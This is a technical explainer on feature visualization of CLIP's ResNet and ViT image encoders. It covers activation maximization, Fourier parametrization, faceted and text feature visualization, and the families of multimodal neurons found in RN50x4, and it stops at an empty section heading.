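# Feature visualization of CLIP image encoders with ResNet and ViT backbones

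## CLIP's two kinds of image encoder and how an image is optimized

Feature visualization produces a picture that gives some idea of what one part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and changes it little by little until that part responds strongly. Researchers developed the technique on networks that sort photographs into fixed categories, and in 2021 a group at OpenAI applied it to CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that matches images with captions. The pictures were often legible for CLIP encoders built from convolutional layers, and they helped reveal multimodal neurons, which respond to one concept as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The same procedure mostly gave illegible patterns for CLIP encoders built as vision transformers.

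### Training by matching captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ measures how closely they point the same way. The contrastive loss, which training tries to make small, is

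$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a single number, learned with the model's other parameters, that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Each batch had $N = 32{,}768$ image-caption pairs. If every image were equally similar to every caption, the loss would be $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4.

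Anything that helps tell an image's own caption from 32,767 others lowers this loss, which has no terms for objects or categories. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, gives the intuition that this requires learning a wide variety of visual concepts together with their names. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to cultural knowledge, which people rely on when they caption pictures on the internet: a photograph from a stadium calls for the name of the sport and perhaps of the player, and a photograph of a politician at a microphone is hard to caption without knowing who is speaking. Text models also tend to learn abstract topics, so either the text encoder has to give these up or the image encoder has to build visual counterparts to them. This explanation is after the fact, but it fits rather well with Goh and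 colleagues' observation that an earlier version of the model, trained to predict captions word by word, seemed to have similar features. The captions may therefore matter more than the contrastive form of the loss.

Training CLIP to match images with captions also rewards it for reading text, because many web images contain words that their captions often repeat. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over almost two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of image–caption pairs. About 55 percent of the images contained text. About 15 percent of all caption words appeared exactly in the accompanying image, or 30 percent counting near matches. Lin and colleagues then painted over the text and measured the similarity between image and caption with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 encoder. The average similarity fell from 0.336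 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they painted over areas of similar shape elsewhere, which shows that the encoder uses the written words. The caption statistics need more care because LAION's makers selected the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, which favoured images whose text matches the caption. The share of such captions in OpenAI's own training set is unknown because that set is private.

Torralba, Materzyńska and Bau (2022) found in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* that the image encoder matches a picture of a word with photographs of scenes the word describes, which suggests that spelling and meaning share a representation. But the encoder is also good at matching nonsense words, so it must process letters to some extent separately from their meaning.

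### The ResNet encoder and the ViT encoder

Radford and colleagues trained image encoders of two designs with the same loss on the same data. A ResNet encoder is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer applies a set of small filters, typically three positions wide, with the same weights at every position of its input, and outputs a grid with one number per filter at each position. One filter's outputs across the grid form a channel, which most writing on CLIP calls a neuron. Deeper in the network, the grid becomes coarser and each position depends on a larger window of the original image. In the RN50x4 encoder, the last convolutional layer has 2,560 channels on a 9 by 9 grid.

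An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging each channel over the grid. CLIP's version uses an attention pooling layer instead. This layer takes the average as a query, compares it with the contents of every position, and returns a weighted sum in which the best-matching positions count most. A final linear map turns this sum into the embedding, the vector that CLIP compares with captions.

A vision transformer (ViT) encoder first cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/32 uses patches 32 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patches. A linear map turns the 3,072 colour values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information for the output. Twelve blocks then process all the vectors. In the attention part of a block, each vector takes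 in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that depend on their contents. The feed-forward layer processes each vector separately, expanding the 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a nonlinear function and compressing the result back to 768. After the last block, a linear map turns the class token into the embedding. A neuron in a ViT encoder is one coordinate of a feed-forward layer, taken over all patches.

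Attention gives every neuron access to the whole image from the first block on, whereas a convolutional neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small window. However, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* that neurons in a ViT trained to classify images still activate at the positions where their features appear, in every layer before the last. For instance, one neuron in layer 5 was active on the gravel of a road and inactive on the lizard sitting there.

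OpenAI released nine encoders.

| Encoder | Input side (pixels) | Blocks | Width | Last grid | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 224 | 16 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| RN101 | 224 | 33 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 512 |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 26 | 2,560 | 9 × 9 | 640 |
| RN50x16 | 384 | 40 | 3,072 | 12 × 12 | 768 |
| RN50x64 | 448 | 64 | 4,096 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 12 | 768 | 7 × 7 | 512 |
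| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 12 | 768 | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 24 | 1,024 | 16 × 16 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 336 | 24 | 1,024 | 24 × 24 | 768 |

Width means the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, or the length of a patch vector in a ViT, whose feed-forward layers are four times as wide. The suffix "x4" marks a ResNet-50 scaled up to use about four times the computation, and the number after the slash in a ViT's name is the side length of a patch in pixels. OpenAI released the weights in stages, adding RN101 and RN50x4 in March 2021, when it published its study of multimodal neurons. OpenAI reported that the ViT design was about three times as compute-efficient as a standard ResNet.

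OpenCLIP is an open-source project that retrains CLIP models on public data and publishes the weights. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used it to train ViT encoders from B/32 up to the larger H/14 and g/14 on LAION data. They used OpenAI's architectures for the sizes that both have, and largely followed its training recipe. Their main change was a batch size of 86,000 to 88,000 pairs. Their ViT-L/14 correctly classified 75.2 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, without training on the labels; OpenAI's scored 75.5 percent. The retrained model was much better at finding the right image for a caption, scoring 71.1 percent against 61.1. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains such differences, so two encoders with the same architecture can differ in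 what they have learned.

There are fewer open retrainings for ResNets than for ViTs. *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights*, a manual page for the ITRA library, lists OpenCLIP weights for RN50 retrained on sets of 12 and 15 million pairs, and for RN101 retrained on the 15 million. For RN50x4 and larger, it lists only OpenAI's originals. OpenCLIP has since added encoders of a newer convolutional design, ConvNeXt. Comparisons of large ResNet and ViT encoders trained on the same pairs are still largely limited to OpenAI's nine, whose training set outsiders cannot inspect.

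### Activation maximization

The optimization behind feature visualization goes by the name of activation maximization. It works because a neural network is differentiable: for any neuron one can compute how a tiny change in each pixel would change the activation. Let $a_{l,i}(x)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on image $x$, summed over all positions. The aim is to find

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\; a_{l,i}(x)$$

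and the usual way to look for it is gradient ascent. Starting from noise, each step replaces $x$ by $x+\eta\,\nabla_x a_{l,i}(x)$, where the gradient $\nabla_x a_{l,i}(x)$ collects the effects of all the pixels and $\eta$ is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts the weights to suit the images, and here the image changes to suit the weights. One can also aim at a single position, at a whole layer or at the final embedding, with nothing else in the procedure changed.

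*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that optimizing an image only to excite a neuron produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns to which the neuron still responds strongly. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, which leaves plenty of room for images that excite a neuron without looking like anything. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network give a wrong answer.

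The noise comes partly from layers that downsample the image. When a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every second pixel falls into two windows and the pixels between fall into only one. The gradient is then larger on alternate pixels, so gradient ascent produces a checkerboard pattern. The CLIP ResNets average neighbouring values before most downsampling steps, which should weaken the effect. Olah and colleagues consider this mechanism an important part of the explanation but do not fully understand the rest. Most working recipes combine three standard remedies.

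Smoothness penalties reduce the noise directly. A common one is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which is multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracted from the objective. Blurring the image a little at every step has much the same effect, because it penalizes high spatial frequencies (fine detail) more than low ones. But sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so the penalty suppresses real contours along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs the image while preserving edges, helps slightly.

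Augmentations make the target harder to reach by accident. Before each step the procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, and only a pattern that still activates the neuron after such changes keeps growing. Fine noise depends on exact alignment with the filters and tends to cancel out. Small changes suffice: Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by at most 5 percent, rotate it by at most 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. With several random augmentations $t_k$ per step and a total variation penalty, the objective becomes

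$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{k}\Big(a_{l,i}(t_k(x))-\lambda\,TV(t_k(x))\Big)$$

which is, up to notation, the form that Ghiasi and colleagues use for vision transformers.

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and Fourier parametrization optimizes the strengths of these waves and computes the pixels from them. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. The method therefore writes each wave's coefficient as $c_f = s_f z_f$, with a scale $s_f$ that falls as the frequency $f$ rises, and optimizes $z_f$. Under plain gradient ascent, this multiplies each change in the coefficient by $s_f^2$, because one factor of $s_f$ comes from the gradient and another from converting $z_f$ back to $c_f$. Fine detail can still form, but only if the gradient consistently favours it. Red, green and blue values also rise and fall together in photographs, so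 Olah and colleagues measured their correlation in the training images and optimized along uncorrelated colour axes. Their images took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. In principle, this parametrization doesn't change which images are optimal, only the path towards them. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether it merely speeds up the search or leads to different images, though it still seemed to reduce the noise when all other remedies were off.

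### Dataset examples and polysemantic neurons

An alternative to optimization is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. These dataset examples are natural and often varied, but they can include things that don't affect the neuron. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on lawns, we can't tell from them whether it responds to the dog or the grass. An optimized image contains only what raised the activation, plus any artifacts the remedies didn't prevent. Dataset examples also depend on the collection, so a neuron for a politician's face will be hard to interpret from a collection without politicians.

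Optimized images and dataset examples work best as checks on each other. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, whose optimized image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images at once with a term that rewards differences between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards, so the common element seemed to be fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

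Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One GoogLeNet neuron responded to cat faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues classed 18 percent of a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer as polysemantic. A neuron can also respond to visually different facets of one concept, such as spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man's costume. Distinguishing facets from unrelated subjects requires human judgement about meaning. In either case, gradient ascent moves towards one strongly activating image, which may show only one of the facets or unrelated subjects and give no hint of the others.

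Polysemantic neurons also raise doubt about whether the neuron is the right unit to visualize. A network can represent a concept as a combination of many neurons, which is a direction in the space of their activations. Activation maximization works on such a direction just as it does on one neuron. Olah and colleagues found that random directions are often interpretable, though less often than single neurons. OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron in RN50x4 and found none, even though the model could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood.

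## Visualizing a neuron in a ResNet CLIP encoder

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but did most of their detailed work on RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet encoder. They don't justify this choice at length. Size was probably one reason, since they had trouble with feature visualization on the largest models. In *clip enrichment circuits*, Hough, Liu and Ryan (2021) used the smaller RN50 because OpenAI had not yet released the RN50x4 weights. They found similar features in its last layer, so the exact size may not matter much.

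### Layer and target

The neurons visualized here are the 2,560 channels of the last convolutional layer, rather than the coordinates of the embedding. The contrastive loss depends only on products between image vectors and caption vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together, so there is no particular reason to expect a single embedding coordinate to be meaningful. In the last convolutional layer, a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) acts on each channel separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with individual channels. Goh and colleagues had the impression that single neurons in CLIP, like those in GoogLeNet, are easier to interpret than random directions. It is also fairly easy to estimate which captions a neuron in this layer supports, because only the attention pooling layer separates it from the embedding.

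The objective is the neuron's activation summed over all 81 positions of the grid. *Feature Visualization* uses the same objective for most of its images. A pattern increases the sum wherever it appears, so a typical optimized image repeats its motif several times. This repetition comes from the objective and doesn't show that the neuron responds more strongly to crowds or rows of things.

Optimizing the neuron's value before the ReLU is safer than optimizing its value after. If the neuron is inactive at every position on the initial noise, the value before the ReLU still has a nonzero gradient, but the ReLU's output has zero gradient, so gradient ascent on it cannot change the image.

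### Parametrization, augmentations and settings

Goh and colleagues' article gives no learning rate or number of steps. The obvious starting point is the 2017 Fourier recipe for GoogLeNet, which uses a learning rate of 0.05. It also pads the image by 16 pixels before each round of augmentations and crops the padding off afterwards to prevent artifacts at the edges. These values may need adjusting for RN50x4, a different network with a larger input.

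Augmentations lower the final activation. On one GoogLeNet neuron, the objective after 512 steps was about 2,420 without augmentation and about 1,853 with random shifts of up to two pixels. Roughly a quarter of the activation reached without augmentation seems to have depended on exact alignment, so a higher final activation does not reliably indicate better settings.

Mirroring the image is an unsuitable augmentation because CLIP neurons respond to written words, and reversing the letters would make the text facet harder to visualize. The small rotations and shifts in the 2017 recipe keep words readable.

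A stronger constraint would give prettier pictures: one can optimize the input of a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, so that every candidate looks like a photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes this as the most photorealistic approach, but notes that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the generator. This is a serious drawback for CLIP, where the interesting claim is that a single neuron responds to both a face and a name. A generator that has learned to draw faces would produce convincing ones even if the neuron's gradient only weakly favoured them. Fourier coefficients favour smooth images but contain no information about faces or letters, so any that appear must come from CLIP's gradient.

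### Why facets spoil the image

Gradient ascent can produce an image of just one facet of a neuron, or it can draw several on top of each other, which makes the image nonsensical. Goh and colleagues link this difference to whether the pathways for the facets inhibit each other. For example, GoogLeNet has a dog-head neuron that combines a pathway for heads facing left with one for heads facing right, and each pathway suppresses the other. A mixture of the two therefore activates the neuron less than a clean example of either, so gradient ascent draws heads facing one direction. When the pathways don't inhibit each other, their contributions add up, and a mixture activates the neuron more than either facet alone.

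In RN50, Hough, Liu and Ryan traced where some facets come from. In each channel, the last block of a ResNet adds the output of its convolutions to an unchanged copy of the block's input, which arrives through a shortcut. One channel got its response to football images from the shortcut and its response to babies from the convolutions. Another combined responses to the written word "you" and to bloody wounds. Such cases were the exception, since about 86 percent of the final channels got more than 90 percent of their input through the shortcut when tested on their optimized images. The second-to-last block showed a similar pattern. Hough, Liu and Ryan are uncertain how accurate this measurement is because it uses only one optimized image per channel. If it is accurate, most facets have already merged into a single channel some blocks before the end, and a method for separating them has to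 examine earlier blocks.

There were two earlier ways of doing so. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started the optimization from varied dataset examples instead of noise, in the hope that each would lead to a different facet; *Feature Visualization* reports that this had limited success. Its own remedy was the term that rewards differences between images optimized together. For each image $a$ it computes a matrix $G_a$, whose entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the product of their activations summed over all positions, and adds to the objective

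$$C=-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

where vec writes a matrix out as one long vector. The term is largest when the images activate different combinations of channels. But it doesn't matter to this term what the differences are, so it can introduce unrelated details such as eyes, or separate the images in a way that no person would. One cannot ask it for a face.

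### Faceted feature visualization

Goh's method lets the researcher choose the facet. The first step is to collect images of a theme, such as faces, and train a linear probe to tell them from ordinary photographs. A linear probe is a very simple classifier: it takes the activations in a lower layer of the encoder, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Call the vector of weights $w$. Let $g(x)$ be the lower-layer activations on image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation, from these activations to the target neuron. Faceted feature visualization then maximizes

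$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The first term is the ordinary objective. The second resembles the probe's score, except that the probe receives $g\odot\nabla f$ in place of $g$.

For a ResNet encoder one can work out exactly what this does. Between the lower layer and the target there are only convolutions, fixed rescalings, averages and ReLUs, all of which are linear or piecewise linear. Around almost any given image, $f$ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights:

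$$f(g)=c+\sum_k a_k,\qquad a_k=g_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_k}$$

The number $a_k$ is the contribution of component $k$ to the neuron's activation. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$f(g)+w^{\top}(g\odot\nabla f)=c+\sum_k (1+w_k)\,a_k$$

The method counts the same contributions to the neuron as before, but gives more weight to those typical of the theme and less to untypical ones. It doesn't add a second objective, so a component that contributes nothing to the neuron still counts for nothing, however typical of faces it is.

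A simpler objective, $f(g(x))+w^{\top}g(x)$, adds the probe's score directly, but Goh and colleagues found that it gave far worse images. An imaginary example illustrates a likely reason. Suppose a neuron responds to Christmas, a probe detects faces, and the lower layer has three components. Red cloth affects the neuron but is only slightly typical of faces. Skin texture is very typical of faces but irrelevant to the neuron. White beards affect both the neuron and the probe's score.

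| | Red cloth | Skin texture | White beard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation $g$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Gradient $\nabla f$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Probe weight $w$ | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | |
| Plain term, $w_k g_k$ | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Filtered term, $w_k g_k\,\partial f/\partial g_k$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Slope of the plain objective | 1.2 | 5 | 1.5 | |
| Slope of the filtered objective | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | |

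Skin texture contributes 10 of the plain term's 11.6 and nothing to the filtered term's 1.1. The last two rows matter most because they show the slopes, which gradient ascent follows. Under the plain objective, adding more skin gives the fastest increase, and the result would be a generic face that has little to do with Christmas. Under the filtered objective, the slope for skin is zero. The slope for beards doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the slope for red cloth rises only from 1 to 1.2, so the image moves towards a face with a white beard.

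The gradient factor also keeps the two terms in proportion across neurons, some of which have much larger activations than others. If $f$ doubles, so does its gradient, and the filtered term doubles with it. With the plain objective, one would have to rebalance the two terms for every neuron. One still has to choose the overall size of $w$, since larger probe weights push the image more strongly towards the theme. If $w_k$ is below $-1$, the component's contribution to the objective changes sign, so the optimization suppresses the component although it would help activate the neuron.

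The filter uses the gradient at the current image, and a ReLU that is off passes no gradient. If the whole pathway for a facet is inactive at the start, the filtered objective has nothing to reinforce. A face in the result also doesn't mean that the neuron prefers faces, because the researcher asked for one. Researchers can learn how much the facet matters by comparing the activation $f$ itself across facets and looking for faces among the dataset examples. Goh and colleagues support the method with examples and their own judgement of image quality, but give no measurements.

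The architecture, indoor and nature facets used SUN397, a database of scenes. The pose facet used the bounding boxes in VOC2012, which mark the position of objects in photographs. The face facet combined FairFace, which is balanced for race, gender and age, with Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits first assembled for work on image generation. Balance is useful because a probe learns whatever separates its theme from other photographs, so if most of the faces came from one group, the optimized faces might too. OpenAI also shows facets for text and logos but doesn't name their image sets in the article.

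The same filter improves the older diversity term. Goh and colleagues computed the differences between images from $g\odot\nabla f$ instead of $g$ and reported a dramatic gain in quality. This makes sense because the term no longer rewards images for differing in ways that don't affect the neuron.

### Rendering words as images

Optimized images with a text facet often contain letters, but a few distorted letters are weak evidence about which words a neuron responds to. Dataset examples don't always identify the words either. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) compares two automatic methods for labelling 512 neurons in the last layer of RN50 before attention pooling. The older method, MILAN, labelled 168 of them only as "text".

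Goh and colleagues rendered English words as plain images, ran each through the image encoder, and listed the words that activated each neuron most. This test needs no optimization, only one pass through the encoder per word. It also doesn't use the text encoder, so a response shows that the image encoder itself can process written words.

Raw activations need a baseline. When Hough, Liu and Ryan drew the word "Trump" and looked for the most active channel in RN50, they found one that responded to text in general. They then subtracted the activations for the meaningless string "eeeeee" and found meaningful channels in the difference. They also built two tables from the 10,000 most common English words, one mapping each word to its most active channel and the other mapping channels to words. Goh and colleagues subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words before comparing whole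 words. Without that step, the vectors of different words are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 in their example, because all the images show black letters on a white background. An average is probably the better baseline, because subtracting a single string would carry the effects of its length and letter shapes into every result.

Some CLIP neurons respond to letter patterns such as "-ing", and their activation falls roughly with the number of letters one would have to change to match the pattern. If the words that activate a neuron look alike, the neuron may therefore be responding only to their letters. Words that share a meaning but not a spelling, such as "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", are much better evidence that a neuron responds to meaning.

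### Searching for the text that matches a neuron

Text feature visualization, which Goh also developed, starts from the captions instead. It searches for the text that the model would match with an image if only one neuron were active.

The attention pooling layer forms a weighted average of the activation vectors $x_i$ at all positions and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $M$. If all positions hold the same vector $x$, the weights no longer matter, because they sum to one. Up to a constant and a scaling to length one, the embedding is then $Mx$, and its match with a caption vector $v$ is

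$$v^{\top}Mx=\sum_n x_n\,(v\cdot m_n)$$

where $m_n$ is column $n$ of $M$. Each neuron thus has a fixed direction $m_n$ in the embedding space, and $v\cdot m_n$ is the support that one unit of its activation gives to the caption. The task is to find the text with the largest $v\cdot m_n$. Text consists of separate symbols, so one can't nudge it along a gradient as one nudges a pixel. Goh and colleagues used hill climbing instead, which tries changes to a candidate and keeps those that raise the score.

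The results mix recognizable words with incoherent text. The text for one sleepiness neuron included "in a deep sleep" followed by unrelated words, and the text for a shock neuron began with "omg!". The objective doesn't reward grammar, so the incoherent text is the counterpart of the noise in an unconstrained image. The published texts were picked by hand from a set of 28, so the typical result may be less clear.

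Optimized images, dataset examples and rendered words all show what activates a neuron, while the matching text shows how that activation affects the output. The two can differ. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to question marks also helps the model match pictures with captions about curiosity.

Goh and colleagues tested a related calculation, which runs from captions to neurons, by feeding the encoder a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the top neuron for an emotion word. The image's match with that word went up. This is encouraging for the approximation, but a blank image is almost the ideal case because its positions are nearly alike. In a photograph they differ, and the pooling layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights over the positions and its own part of $M$. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*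 (2025) finds that a neuron's contribution through one head lies along a single line in the embedding space, whereas its total contribution does not. The direction $m_n$ is the sum of the directions for each head in the special case where the neuron's weighted average activation is the same for every head. In real images these averages differ, so a neuron may support somewhat different captions depending on which heads give the most weight to the positions where it is active. One could run the same text search for each pair of neuron and head.

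### OpenAI Microscope and the released code

OpenAI estimated that systematically visualizing a network's neurons can take hundreds of GPU hours. It built Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron in several vision models, so that others could look up the results and link to them. In March 2021, OpenAI added optimized images, dataset examples and text feature visualizations for every neuron in RN50x4. Hough, Liu and Ryan used the site's RN50 pages and downloaded the optimized images for their measurements. OpenAI's announcement still links to Microscope, but the collection may not stay online, so it is safer to keep copies of any images used in later work.

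Ecosyste.ms' *clip-featurevis*, a catalogue entry for the released code's repository, gives its size as under 8 kilobytes and its last change as 21 March 2021. It describes the contents as code for reproducing some of the article's diagrams. In 2025 SourcePulse's *CLIP-featurevis* listed the project as inactive. According to its project page, *Lucid*, the library that generated Microscope's images at its launch, works only with TensorFlow 1, and its volunteer maintainers can offer little technical help.

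Rewriting the procedure in a current framework is probably easier than getting the old software to run. OpenAI's weights for RN50x4 are public, and the basic loop needs only the gradient of one channel, a Fourier parametrization and a few random transformations. The faceted version also needs a trained probe and the gradient of the neuron with respect to the lower layer. Because $f$ is piecewise linear in these encoders, one can treat that gradient as constant within each step, which avoids computing second derivatives.

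## What optimized images showed in ResNet CLIP encoders

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first multimodal neuron in CLIP, which responds to Spider-Man, while looking through dataset examples rather than optimized images. Goh developed faceted feature visualization later. In the published study, Goh and colleagues combined optimized images with dataset examples and English words rendered as images. Many findings draw on all three, but the most careful measurements used hand-labelled real images.

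### The Spider-Man neuron and concept cells in the brain

The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in RN50x4. Among real images, it responds to photographs of spiders and of the costumed hero, comic-book drawings, spider-themed icons and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a general person detector, neuron 483 of GoogLeNet. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or written words.

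Goh and colleagues frame their study with a comparison to concept cells in the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, described neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that responded to very different pictures of the same person. The most famous responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some in her Catwoman costume, to drawings of her and to her written name. Another responded to Jennifer Aniston and, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found a *Friends* neuron that responds to her.

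Later recordings make the resemblance between CLIP neurons and human neurons look weaker. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented six epilepsy patients with three photographs, the written name and the spoken name of each of several people, 30 times each. When two photographs of the same person both activated a neuron, its responses to them differed significantly in strength in only 20 percent of cases. These responses were nearly all-or-nothing, whereas CLIP neurons respond by degrees, and more weakly to things that are only associated with their main subject.

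Written names also activate fewer of the brain's selective neurons than the Halle Berry example might suggest. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,415 units (single neurons or small groups of them) in 17 patients. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27 percent) also responded to the written name of what it showed.

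*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compared whole patterns of activity instead, because brain scans cannot resolve single cells. Networks trained on both images and text accounted for activity in the hippocampus better than networks trained on either alone. This supports a resemblance between the representations as a whole, which could exist even if no individual neurons match. Goh and colleagues worry that the term "concept neuron" encourages people to read too much into CLIP, and they prefer to think of these neurons as visual versions of the topic features in text models.

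### Families of neurons

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models and sorted selected neurons into families by hand. They labeled each neuron after looking at its optimized images and hundreds of other images that activated it. The neuron numbers in the table are for RN50x4 and come from OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the post that announced the study.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Examples |
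|---|---|---|
| People | One public or historical figure | Donald Trump, Jesus Christ |
| Fictional universes | Characters and objects from one fictional world | Spider-Man, Star Wars |
| Emotions | Expressions, body language and words for one mental state | Happiness, surprise |
| Regions | Names, maps, buildings, clothing, wildlife and faces | Australia, US West Coast |
| Religions | Symbols, buildings and texts | |
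| Personal traits | Gender, age, facial features | Moustaches |
| Art styles | How someone drew, rendered or photographed the image | 75, 122, 587 |
| Image features | Objects and other details | Watermarks, bunny ears |
| Brands | One brand's identity | |
| Holidays | Names, decorations and traditions | Christmas |
| Time | A time of day, season, year or era | Morning, which includes breakfast |
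| Counting | Several copies of the same person or thing | 17, 202, 310 |
| Colours | Objects of one colour and words for them | Yellow |
| Typography | Letter patterns | "-ing" |

A further group covers abstract concepts that fit none of these families.

Optimized images often add a specific scene to what the other evidence shows. The Jesus Christ neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name, and its optimized image shows him as a baby in the Virgin Mary's arms. The Hitler neuron responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols, historical documents and, more loosely, German food. Its optimized image shows swastikas and what looks like a Nazi salute. Images optimized with the face facet for emotion neurons show people smiling, crying or wide-eyed with shock. These pictures all fit the neurons' labels, but the people who chose the labels had already seen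 the pictures, so the match doesn't independently confirm the labels.

Words provide a different kind of evidence. The happiness neuron responds to both smiles and the word "joy", which have no visual pattern in common. The surprise neuron responds to faces, even mostly hidden ones, and to "OMG!" and "WTF". A neuron for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. But Goh and colleagues found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Japanese writing activates the neuron for the corresponding region, apparently regardless of what the text means.

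Region neurons also respond to their part of an unlabelled world map. They range from a neuron for the whole Northern Hemisphere, which responds to bears, moose and conifers, to neurons for parts of countries. A neuron for a large region often stays inactive when a more specific one applies. For example, the United States neuron generally doesn't respond to things found only on the West Coast. The regions that have a neuron vary between models. All the models examined have one for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with a Europe neuron.

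Goh and colleagues estimated how many neurons are regional using only responses to rendered words. For 64 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5 percent), the five words that activated them most were all explicitly geographic. This count excludes neurons whose top words only imply a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. They therefore grouped neurons by how many of their top five words were geographic and estimated the share of regional neurons in each group. The resulting overall estimate was about 4 percent under a conservative definition and perhaps 8 percent under a liberal one.

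The families are a selection of striking cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical neuron. A separate sample of 50 neurons from the same layer is better evidence. Goh and colleagues classed 38 of them (76 percent) as interpretable, 9 (18 percent) as polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 3 (6 percent) as so far uninterpretable. The 95 percent confidence interval is 64 to 88 percent for the interpretable share and roughly 2 to 16 percent for the uninterpretable share.

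These intervals cover only sampling error. The researchers made the judgements themselves, and they give no criterion for "interpretable" and no measure of agreement with a second rater. A neuron that detects only watermarks would count as interpretable, so the 76 percent is not the share of multimodal neurons, which they don't report.

### Donald Trump, East Africa and South Africa

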